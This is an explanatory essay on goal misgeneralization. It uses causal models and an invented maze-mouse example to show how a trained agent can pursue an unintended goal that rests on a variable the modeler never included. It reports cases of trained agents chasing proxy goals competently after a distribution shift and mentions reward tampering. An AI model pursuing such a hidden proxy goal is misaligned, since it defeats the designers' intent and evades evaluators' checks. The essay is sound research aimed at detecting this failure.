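# When a trained agent's goal is missing from the causal model used to describe it

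## Causal models, learned goals and a mouse in a maze

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in situations it did not encounter in training but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended, even though training rewarded the intended goal correctly. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a software mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

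Several researchers have used causal models to define this failure. A causal model is a set of variables, with equations or probabilities that specify how each variable depends on others and what changes when someone sets one from outside. The modeler chooses these variables without examining the trained system. Training may well produce a system that responds to a feature, or a mixture of features, for which the causal model has no variable. In that case, it is far from clear how useful the definitions are or where the missing variable could come from.

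### Variables, arrows and interventions

A variable is any feature of a situation that can take more than one value, such as the temperature, whether an alarm is ringing, or which square of a maze holds the cheese. A causal graph draws variables as nodes and direct influences as arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake may set off an alarm, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls. Two arrows run into the alarm and one runs out. The graph shows only the structure. It becomes a causal model when numbers are added, such as the probability that the alarm rings when there is an earthquake and no burglar.

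The direction of the arrows matters because of interventions, which set a variable, or change what determines its value, from outside the system. Suppose a technician switches the alarm on by hand. The company will probably call, since the arrow from alarm to call still holds, but switching the alarm on doesn't make a burglary more likely. Someone who only hears the alarm should think a burglary more likely than before. Pearl writes the probability of a burglary as P(burglar | alarm) after hearing the alarm and P(burglar | do(alarm)) after switching it on.

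*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal models in which each variable has an equation that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and its own random term, which stands for whatever the modeler left out. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations unchanged. A soft intervention replaces it with a different equation instead of a constant. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an AI weather reporter. In its training data, the temperature varies around 10°C with a standard deviation of 5. Reports then start to arrive from hotter countries, where the temperature varies around 20°C with a standard deviation of 4. This is a soft intervention because the equation for temperature changes without becoming a constant, and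 the rest of the model stays the same.

This lets researchers describe a distribution shift, the difference between training and deployment, as an intervention on the training environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) build their results on this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, but they also mention that it does not fit some changes naturally. Moving objects around or adding noise to an input is easy to write as an intervention, but changing the set of variables is not, because an intervention needs a variable to act on. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that every causal model also assumes a procedure for measuring each variable and for setting it. The burglar model can use the variable "Alarm" only if the modeler has settled what counts as ringing and how one would make it ring.

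### Adding an agent

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks an agent's decisions and the utility that the agent is trained or assumed to maximize. By convention, decisions are squares, utilities are diamonds and everything else is a circle. An arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides. The modeler writes no equation for the decision, because it is determined by the agent's policy, a rule that takes the available information and returns a decision, perhaps with some randomness. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

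Kenton and colleagues give an example small enough to compute by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse gets utility 1 for reaching it. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30, so the optimal policy is to choose right.

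There are two ways to intervene here. Someone could pick the mouse up in a single run and put it on the left square, which sets one variable once and gives the mouse nothing to learn from. Or someone could change how the cheese is placed, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1. The two figures then trade places, and a mouse that keeps learning over many runs will switch to going left. Most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a learning algorithm adjusts an agent by trial so that its behaviour earns more of a numerical reward, would not switch. The policy usually stays fixed once training ends, so the mouse would keep heading right until someone retrained it. For this reason Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process, and not the finished policy alone, as the agent. Langosco and colleagues tested goal misgeneralization in finished policies, which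 have stopped learning and keep following the old rule when the world changes.

### Reward, policy and goal

It is easy to say "the mouse's goal" and mean any of three different things.

The reward is the number that the training procedure gives the agent, and designers can get it wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. A mismatch between the two is a different problem from goal misgeneralization, which by definition arises under correct rewards. Langosco's mouse, for example, was rewarded only for reaching the cheese.

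The policy is what training produces. For the mouse, it is a neural network that takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a move.

The goal is something an observer attributes to the policy because it makes the behaviour easier to explain and predict. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a policy's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well. The network need not contain any representation of the goal or any desire to reach it, and the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals at once.

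Attributed goals can still be right or wrong, in that they can predict behaviour well or badly. A natural check, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), is to compare what the agent does with what an optimal policy for a candidate goal would do. This requires having a candidate goal first. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin stood next to a wall at the far right end of every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Both "move right" and "get to the wall" explain that. To separate the two, they made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. However, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So "move right"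 describes the behaviour better, while "get to the wall" describes the critic better. The researchers could discover this because they had thought of the wall as a possible goal.

In goal misgeneralization, unlike an ordinary breakdown, the agent remains competent. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training it learned to follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering skilfully around the obstacles while collecting repeated negative rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization. It was also the worse of the two, since an agent that does nothing avoids the penalties.

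"Reach the corner" and "follow the bot" are proxy goals, which call for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in some new situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a maze non-distinguishing if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a maze does not discourage the proxy. One remedy is to add mazes that do distinguish the two goals, and even a few can help a lot. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. But this separates the coin only from the end of the level, so any other feature that still accompanied the coin in every level would have remained as good a target as the coin itself.

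### A mouse with a stranger goal

The running example from here on is an invented mouse that nobody has trained. Its main merit is that one can work out all its behavior on paper.

The modeler draws four variables. C is the square where the cheese lies. D is the mouse's decision, simplified to a single choice of which square to head for. X is the square the mouse reaches. There is no ice this time, so X is always the square it chose. U is the utility, which is 1 if X = C and 0 otherwise. An arrow runs from C to D because the mouse can see where the cheese is. Another runs from D to X, and both X and C have arrows into U.

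The walls differ from maze to maze, and some squares are next to a wall while others are open on all four sides. The modeler omits the wall layout from the causal model. This seems sensible, because U depends only on X and C, and the mouse reaches any square it heads for, whatever the layout.

During training, the cheese is always in the top right corner ("the corner" from now on). The trained policy scores every square and goes to the one with the highest score. A square gets 2 points if it is yellow and touches a wall, and 1 point if it is the corner. Only the cheese is yellow.

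A rule like this is odd, but scores are a fair way to describe trained agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first in new mazes. They fitted a single score to each object, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents also gave different weights to the features of the objects they had trained on, with shape tending to count for more than colour. (Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in a maze agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.) Both teams built the colours and shapes into their mazes, so they knew which features to look for. Their results do not show how often a network learns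 a combination like "yellow and against a wall", but the example does not require such combinations to be common.

In training, the cheese is in the corner. For this case, the table shows the value of ending on a square under the intended goal, the corner proxy and the mouse's actual rule.

| Square in a training maze | "Reach the cheese" | "Reach the corner" | The mouse's score |
|---|---|---|---|
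| The corner, with the cheese in it | 1 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Any other square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns have their only maximum in the same place. A mouse that wants cheese, a mouse that wants corners and the mouse with the score will all head for the corner in every training maze and collect a reward of 1. More training of the same sort would not distinguish them, because they would behave the same way in every maze.

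The modeler left a variable, W, out of the causal model. W is 1 if at least one side of the cheese's square is a wall and 0 if all four sides are open. The mouse's rule gives the cheese's square a score of 2W, plus 1 if that square is the corner. An empty corner scores 1, and every other square scores 0.

W = 1 throughout training, because the corner has the maze's outer wall on two sides whatever the interior layout. Since W never varied, nobody watching the training runs had a reason to think of it. C, D, X and U don't determine W in general, because the same square may be next to a wall in one maze and in the open in another. But the image the mouse receives includes the walls, so its decision can depend on W, even though the only arrow into D in the modeler's diagram comes from C.

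## What formal definitions of goal misgeneralization assume about variables

The mouse's rule uses W, which is missing from the modeler's causal model. Whether the mouse still counts as a case of goal misgeneralization depends on which goals a definition lets an observer attribute to it, and the published definitions differ a lot on this.

### Agents, devices and a list of rewards

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run. Each run leaves a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations the policy was in and the moves it made. On the "agent" explanation, the policy was pursuing some reward function R. On the "device" explanation, it was carrying out some fixed rule d that need not serve any purpose. Nobody knows R or d in advance, so each explanation averages over a set of candidates, weighted by a prior (how plausible each candidate was before the run):

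p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agent is higher than p_device on average over its trajectories there. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this as semi-formal, because it spells out goal-directedness but not how low the reward has to be. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues work with regret instead, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.)

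The definition's assumptions about variables lie in its set of candidate rewards. Langosco and colleagues computed both averages in a small gridworld, using one candidate reward function per accessible square, which gave 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. The method separated the cases as intended. For a policy that kept going to the goal's old position, −log p was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means better predicted), so the probability that it was an agent was 0.9999. For a policy that got stuck when they moved its starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability fell to 0.07.

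That list works if goals are fixed places. It doesn't include "reach the goal square wherever it is", so a policy that does this reliably would count as pursuing a different reward each time the goal moved. It also doesn't include the invented mouse's rule. The best-fitting entry is the cheese's square when the cheese touches a wall, and the corner when the cheese is in the open. Every run looks goal-directed, but the entry that fits one run may not fit the next.

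Langosco and colleagues admit that defining a useful prior over objectives is generally hard and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For the video games, they proposed a goal for each agent by hand, noting that other goals might fit but that one plausible proxy was enough for their purposes. This is reasonable for showing that goal misgeneralization exists, but less helpful for finding out which goal an agent has.

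### A definition without a model

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without reward functions or priors, so their definition covers any learning system. They call a trained model capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. The goals consistent with its behaviour are the capabilities it exhibits without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Langosco's definition does not require the model to be capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional.

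Under this definition, a goal is any task that someone can state. "Go to the yellow square if it touches a wall, and otherwise to the corner" is a goal, so the mouse fits the definition without any change. The drawback is that a verbal description can seem more precise than it is. In one of the paper's examples, an agent collects apples, avoids monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. It was trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after most of the monsters were gone. The paper summarizes the misgeneralized goal as "collect apples and shields". Its fuller account describes a spectrum, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present, and places the agent somewhere in the middle. The summary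 fits an agent there that trades shields against apples at a fixed rate, but it also fits one whose preference depends on a further feature, such as the distance to the nearest monster.

### Goals inside a causal influence diagram

Friedl and colleagues give the most exact definition, and they state it inside a causal influence diagram. An agent, in their sense, is a map that returns a policy for every intervention on the diagram's variables. It is robustly capable on a set of interventions, with respect to some utility function, if every policy it returns for that set is optimal. Let S be the set of interventions that the developers can use in training, U the training utility and Ũ some other utility function. They then define three things:

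- The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, under every intervention in S, both have the same set of optimal policies.
- Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is an intervention under which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U, meaning that its expected U is far below the best attainable.
- An agent goal misgeneralises on new interventions if it is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and on the new interventions it is robustly capable with respect to some other Ũ while its policies are very suboptimal for U. This is their Definition 9.

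"Far below" has no number attached, much like "low reward" in Langosco's version.

By their Lemma 1, if the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on S, then the strategy may output one that goal misgeneralises. The four-variable model from the maze is enough to follow the proof. U equals 1 if X = C. Let Ũ equal 1 if X is the corner, and let S contain only the intervention that puts the cheese in the corner.

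1. Take an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every intervention. Here this is a mouse that always heads for the corner.
2. Under any intervention in S, the environment is ambiguous, so whatever is optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U. The corner mouse gets the cheese in every training maze.
3. The training strategy may output any agent with a perfect record on S, and this is one of them.
4. Because Ũ diverges from U, there is some intervention, necessarily outside S, under which every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. Putting the cheese on any other square will do. The corner mouse then gets 0 where a cheese-seeking mouse would get 1.

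The lemma shows that goal misgeneralization is possible but doesn't give its probability. A real training algorithm is more likely to produce some agents with a perfect record than others. Langosco and colleagues think that whether goal misgeneralization occurs depends mostly on these biases, which the lemma leaves out.

Nothing in the proof is wrong when it comes to the mouse with the stranger goal. But the proof needs the other goal as an ingredient, already written as a Ũ on the diagram. Four premises stand behind that:

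1. Every relevant distribution shift is an intervention on the model's variables.
2. The agent and the modeler share those variables.
3. The agent's unintended goal is a function of them.
4. There is a second utility function for which the agent's behaviour is optimal, and its existence tells us something about the agent.

### Shifts that the model cannot register

Shifts in the variables that the modeler included can safely be treated as interventions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe a shift as a table of probabilities for how often each value of a variable turns into each other value. For example, if a variable takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the shift turns every 3 into a 1 or a 2 with equal chance, then 1 and 2 each occur half the time and 3 never does. They prove that for any starting distribution and any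 target distribution, some such table turns one into the other, so an intervention can produce any change in the distribution of an included variable.

The result covers only the state variables in the model, and other work in this tradition has the same limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) represents two environments as causal models over the same variables, and a shift as a change in the equation or random term of at least one variable. Kenton and colleagues use experiments to discover which variables are decisions, but they too start from a given list of variables.

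Suppose the cheese is placed on a square away from the outer edge of the maze, which the modeler writes as do(C = c), and the mouse goes to the cheese. The inner walls are then rebuilt so that a square that used to touch a wall is open on all sides, and the mouse goes to the corner instead. The modeler has to write do(C = c) both times, because only the equation for C has changed in the model. An agent as Friedl and colleagues define it returns one policy for each intervention, but the modeler has seen two behaviours under one intervention. Averaging over layouts restores a single policy, but the mouse then seems to choose at random between the cheese and the corner.

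### Sharing the variables

Friedl and colleagues state the second premise explicitly. They distinguish the true causal model of the environment from the agent's subjective model, and assume that both contain the same variables. They also assume that the agent's decision has the same incoming arrows in both models, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. They list the assumption of shared variables among the paper's limitations. It sets aside ontology mismatch, where the agent's variables don't correspond to the modeler's. They leave translation between different sets of variables to future work.

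They make this assumption in their treatment of honesty, where a question has to refer to a variable that the agent also has. They ask what an honest answer could be if the variable maps to nothing in the agent's world model. Definition 9 doesn't mention the subjective model, but it takes both Ũ and the interventions from the same diagram, so it can describe an agent's goal only if the diagram contains the variables needed to express that goal. The mouse example also violates the assumption about incoming arrows, because the walls affect the mouse's decision through the picture.

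One could instead locate the goal inside the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines internally represented goals broadly, including both reward models that a policy has explicitly learned and other learned representations that play a similar role. For example, a policy might plan using a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make things worse, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. On this account, the mouse has its goal whether or not a causal diagram can express it. An observer still needs terms to describe that goal, and now has to find them in the network.

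### Definable and undefinable goals

A goal is definable in a causal model if it can be written as a function of the model's variables, even if no single variable stands for it. Otherwise it is undefinable. "Reach the corner", "reach the cheese or the corner" and "reach the square to the left of the cheese" are all definable from C and X.

The mouse's goal is not a function of C, D and X, because these variables don't determine W. If the mouse reaches the cheese on the same inner square in two mazes, and that square touches a wall in only one of them, its score is 2 in one maze and 0 in the other, although C, D and X have the same values in both.

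Whether a goal is definable depends on the causal model. With W added, the mouse's goal becomes a function of the variables (2W if X = C, plus 1 if X is the corner), and Lemma 1 applies to it as it does to "reach the corner".

The obvious advice is to add more variables. At the extreme, a full-state model describes the environment completely, so every goal about the environment is definable in it. In a maze of 5 × 5 squares, the mouse and the cheese can each be on any of 25 squares. There are 40 places between neighbouring squares where a wall can stand, which gives 2⁴⁰ layouts, or about 1.1 trillion, and roughly 690 trillion states in total. A yes-or-no goal classifies each state as success or failure, so the number of such goals is 2 raised to the power of roughly 690 trillion. These include the mouse's preference for yellow squares against walls, but also every arbitrary collection of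 states that nobody would call a goal. By comparison, a list like the one in Langosco's gridworld would have 25 entries.

A coarse model may exclude the agent's goal, and then no test built on that model can find it. A full-state model is sure to include the goal, but the modeler still has to choose which functions of the state to test. The modeler also has to decide how finely to describe the state. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's framework, the state is a list of variables that the modeler supplies, and a list of squares and walls leaves out detail in the picture that the mouse receives.

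### Utilities that fit any behaviour

The premise that a second utility function exists causes the most trouble of the four, though it looks like the weakest, because an agent can do badly after a shift without having a second goal. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize an outcome Y, which blood pressure also affects. It has learned exactly what each treatment does in training, where, by their equations, treatment 0 succeeds in 40% of cases and treatment 1 in 60%. Then the AI moves to patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on everything in the training data but differ for these patients. In the first, treatment 0 now succeeds in 20% of cases and treatment 1 in 80%. In the second, the figures are 80% and 40%. If the first model is true and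 the AI has learned the second, it will switch to treatment 0 and do very badly by its original utility, which it still has. Definition 9 requires only that the switch be optimal for some other Ũ, such as a utility that rewards giving treatment 0 to patients on the second drug, so it can count a wrong belief as a wrong goal.

The same construction works for every fixed policy. Suppose a trained network always makes the same decision when given the same information. Define Ũ to equal 1 if the decision matches the network's and 0 otherwise, and the network is optimal for Ũ under every intervention. The agent in the study by Shah and colleagues that got stuck when they turned its view upside down is optimal for a utility that rewards getting stuck. If such utilities are allowed, Definition 9 covers every breakdown that reduces a capable agent's reward enough, and it no longer distinguishes a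 lost capability from a wrong goal.

Friedl and colleagues place no restriction on Ũ in Definition 9. Their appendix and surrounding definitions contain two conditions that might serve as one, and neither does the job:

- Substantial divergence rules out a utility that pays the same for everything, because some policies that are optimal for it are also optimal for U. It rules out "reach the cheese or the corner" for the same reason. However, it is a condition in Lemma 1 and not part of Definition 9, and the utility that pays a network for its own decisions would pass it anyway whenever those decisions are bad enough.
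- Domain dependence requires that a policy that is optimal under one distribution of the environment's variables stops being optimal under another. This would exclude the own-decisions utility, for which one policy is always optimal. But the paper imposes it only on theorems that rest on the results of Richens and Everitt. It would also exclude too much. In the four-variable model, "head for the corner" is optimal for the corner goal wherever the cheese is, so domain dependence would throw out the standard example of goal misgeneralization.

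Shah and colleagues rule out made-up goals informally. They require the agent in each example to do almost as well as possible on some "non-trivial task", and they leave the reader to judge which tasks qualify. The prior in the definition by Langosco and colleagues serves the same purpose, since any sensible prior would give little weight to a utility made up to fit one odd policy.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a policy's decisions can be predicted by assuming that it pursues some utility function, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Unlike Definition 9, this measure gives partial credit. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for two options (the natural logarithm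 of 2). They avoid the trivial result by letting the utility depend only on a chosen set of target variables, which can leave out the policy's own actions. They warn that the score may be misleadingly low if the policy pursues something outside that set.

We can calculate this measure for the mouse with the stranger goal in a 5 × 5 maze. The cheese is on one of the nine inner squares, chosen at random, and that square touches a wall in half of the mazes. The maximum score is the natural logarithm of 25, about 3.22.

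| Variables the goal may depend on | Best-fitting goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X | The corner above all, then any inner square | 1.43 |
| X and C | The cheese or the corner, equally good | 2.53 |
| X, C and W | The cheese if it touches a wall, otherwise the corner | 3.22 |

In training, where the mouse always goes to the corner, all three rows would score 3.22. In the new mazes, leaving out W lowers the score only from 3.22 to 2.53, so a modeler who had never thought of walls would conclude that the mouse is strongly goal-directed and wants the cheese or the corner. Definition 9 allows the same mistake. Going to either square is optimal for "the cheese or the corner", so the coin-tossing mouse is robustly capable with respect to that utility, and it misses the cheese half the time.

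The 3.22 in the last row isn't good evidence either. X always equals D here, so a utility over X, C and W can reward any fixed rule that picks a square from C and W. A mouse that always ran to the square on the left of the cheese would also score 3.22. Excluding actions helps only if the remaining variables don't reveal the actions. For example, a goal that concerns only where a long walk ends doesn't determine most of the route.

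For some systems the exclusion rules out too much. The weather reporter of Friedl and colleagues only gives answers, and the intended utility is 1 if the answer matches the measurement. If Ũ may not depend on the answer, then neither "answer truthfully" nor "answer what the evaluator believes" is a possible goal, and these are the two goals their paper is about. MacDermott and colleagues similarly say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

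They also mention the option of allowing every utility function and penalizing the complex ones. But a function's complexity depends on the terms available for writing it. If W is one of those terms, the mouse's goal takes one line. Written in terms of the colours of individual pixels, the goal is a long formula that has to detect yellow, find the edges of a square and check each edge for a wall. A penalty on length might well favour "the cheese or the corner" over that formula.

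## What the model reports when the goal's variable is missing

Suppose the modeler tests the mouse in 1,000 new mazes and moves the cheese from the corner to an inner square, one not along the outer wall. In 600 of the mazes, the layout is such that the cheese's square touches a wall. The modeler doesn't record this, because W isn't in the model. The mouse follows its rule, going to the cheese in those 600 mazes and to the corner in the other 400.

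Of the 1,000 runs in the modeler's records, 600 ended at the cheese and 400 in the corner. Suppose also that each inner square touches a wall in 60% of the mazes, so C doesn't help predict whether a run ends at the cheese or in the corner. The best description in C, D, X and U is then a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.6 and for the corner with probability 0.4. This doesn't look suspicious, because all 1,000 mazes distinguish the two goals in the sense of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, so the test was fair, and trained agents do sometimes split their choices between two targets.

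### A random mixture of two goals

To find a utility over C and X that makes this behaviour optimal, let a be the value of reaching the cheese and b the value of reaching the corner. The mouse gets 0.6a + 0.4b on average. If a is larger than b, it would do better by always going to the cheese, and if b is larger, by always going to the corner. The mixture is therefore optimal only if a = b and no other square is worth more. But with such a utility, a 90/10 split or always going to one of the two places would be equally optimal. The utility can't determine the 0.6, so the modeler has to specify it separately.

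The modeler could instead assume that the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness allows for this. For a single decision, it compares the behaviour with policies that choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). The choice is random at β = 0 and approaches the optimal one as β grows. If the only options are the cheese, worth 1, and the corner, worth 0, a β of about 0.41 reproduces the 60/40 split exactly.

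The same runs can make the mouse look almost aimless or strongly goal-directed, depending on how the modeler defines the decision D. If D has two values, "cheese" and "corner", the mouse scores 0.02 out of a possible 0.69. If D ranges over all 25 squares, as in the earlier calculation, it scores about 2.55 out of 3.22.

The modeler then builds 1,000 mazes with wider corridors, where the cheese touches a wall in only 10% of placements.

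| Set of 1,000 mazes | Cheese touches a wall | Mixture predicts the cheese | Model with W predicts the cheese | Mouse reaches the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 600 | 600 (fitted) | 600 | 600 |
| Wider corridors | 100 | 600 | 100 | 100 |

Chance would move the mixture's figure by about 15 either way, so 100 is far outside the range expected from chance. The modeler might conclude that the mouse has lost interest in cheese, or that wide corridors confuse it. They might also add corridor width to the model, with a 60% chance of getting the cheese in narrow mazes and 10% in wide ones. That model fits all 2,000 runs, but it would fail if someone put a pillar next to every piece of cheese in a wide maze.

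Adding W to the model removes the randomness. Over both sets, the mouse reached the cheese in all 700 mazes where W = 1 and the corner in all 1,300 where W = 0. The model can now express the mouse's score as a utility, which has exactly one best choice in each of these mazes, and no number has to be added by hand. The 0.6 was the share of mazes with W = 1, so it came from the modeler's maze generator.

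### Why "move the cheese" is an ambiguous intervention

Medicine has a well-known example of the same problem. Total cholesterol includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts experiments in which researchers assigned patients to diets meant to raise or lower total cholesterol. Higher cholesterol reduced heart disease in some of these experiments and increased it in others.

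*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a hypothetical version with numbers. The two kinds of cholesterol are each either high or low, and together they determine total cholesterol.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

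Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The probability of heart disease is then 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol the doctor raised. The probability in the whole population is 0.48 in this example, so the same intervention can protect the patient or do harm. The intervention is ambiguous because the total doesn't determine how much of each kind the patient has.

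A randomized trial wouldn't reveal this. If the trial's drug happens to raise HDL, the trial gives 0.1, and the data wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given 0.8. Randomizing deals with differences between patients, but everyone in the treatment group still gets the same drug. Reporting only one of the two figures would be misleading. Spirtes and Scheines think it would be honest to report both, to put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or to say "can't tell".

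An intervention can have an ambiguous effect on one variable and a definite effect on another. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so setting the total to medium gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease however the doctor does it. But HDL causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect on that disease remains ambiguous.

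The intervention "move the cheese to this square" is ambiguous in the same way. Whether the square touches a wall makes no difference to a mouse that seeks cheese, but the trained mouse reaches the cheese with probability 1 if the square touches a wall and 0 if it doesn't. A modeler who had tested the intervention on a cheese-seeking mouse would have found nothing wrong with it, because the ambiguity arises only for a policy that didn't exist when the modeler chose the variables.

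This is also why the modeler got 0.6 and then 0.1. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, study treatments such as "years of education", which lump together many kinds of schooling with different effects on income. They point out that any claim about the effect of such a treatment presupposes a distribution over the ways of carrying it out, although researchers usually leave it unstated. For the mouse, the calculation is short. If P*(W = 1) is the share of placements that touch a wall, then

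P(X = C | do(C = c)) = 1 × P*(W = 1) + 0 × P*(W = 0) = P*(W = 1).

The maze generator fixes P*, and the modeler changed it by widening the corridors.

Total cholesterol is made up of LDL and HDL by definition, but a wall is no part of the cheese's position, so the two cases call for different remedies. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* separates them. One often has to replace a variable that lumps together components with different effects, because changing total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed, for example, just amounts to changing LDL. If a background factor alters a variable's effect, one can keep the variable and hold the factor constant. The modeler can therefore keep C, provided they think to hold W constant. Dong adds that almost every high-level variable depends on its context in this way and that many remain useful within a normal range of contexts.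 In the training mazes, where W was always 1, the four-variable model worked perfectly.

An easier precaution doesn't require knowing W. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proposes that the modeler state how each intervention is carried out, for example by allowing only certain diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL. For the maze, the modeler could write "move the cheese, using this maze generator". The 60% is then a correct prediction for that generator, and there is no reason to expect it from another one. Specifying the generator prevents a false prediction but doesn't identify the goal.

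The list of variables also affects what counts as a single intervention. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* defines a manipulation of some variables as an action that sets them and leaves the model's other variables alone, so adding a variable can change which variables an action manipulates. In the four-variable model, moving the cheese from a wall into the open sets C alone. If W is included, the same move sets both C and W, and the modeler would know to vary them separately.

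A badly chosen variable can make a causal model's arrows wrong, as well as its probabilities. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, imagine a researcher who records total cholesterol and two diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. In the population the diseases are independent. Among patients with medium cholesterol, exactly one of the two kinds is high, so a patient without one disease is more likely to have the other. This pattern normally indicates two causes with a common effect, and a standard search algorithm would return a model in which both diseases cause cholesterol. Casini and colleagues show that a researcher can't detect the faulty variable from such patterns of independence alone. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a cholesterol example in which neither direction of the arrow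 between total cholesterol and heart disease gives a valid model. In the maze, by comparison, the arrow from C to D is real, and only the probabilities are wrong.

### Finding the agent by experiment

So far the modeler has assumed the mouse is an agent and looked for its utility. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues try to find out by experiment which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

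To test for adaptation, they pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary one depends on the variables with arrows into it. In their example of the mouse on ice, the mechanism of X is the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go (0.75). The mechanism of U is the probability that the cheese is on the right (0.9), and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes a mechanism over many runs, so that a learning mouse has time to adjust. The procedure then goes as follows:

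1. Take two variables, hold all others fixed, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. The mouse on ice switches to the left when the cheese is mostly there. It also switches if the ice gets so bad that it ends up on the intended side only a quarter of the time, because aiming left is now the better way to reach the right. So both mechanisms have an arrow into the decision rule.
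2. Cut a variable off from everything it affects, and check whether the decision rule still responds to its mechanism. If U no longer depends on X, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. U affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to its mechanism.
3. Cut the decision off from its own effects. If the mouse's choice no longer influences where it ends up, the response to U's mechanism disappears as well, so the mouse was adapting for the sake of what its choice brings about.
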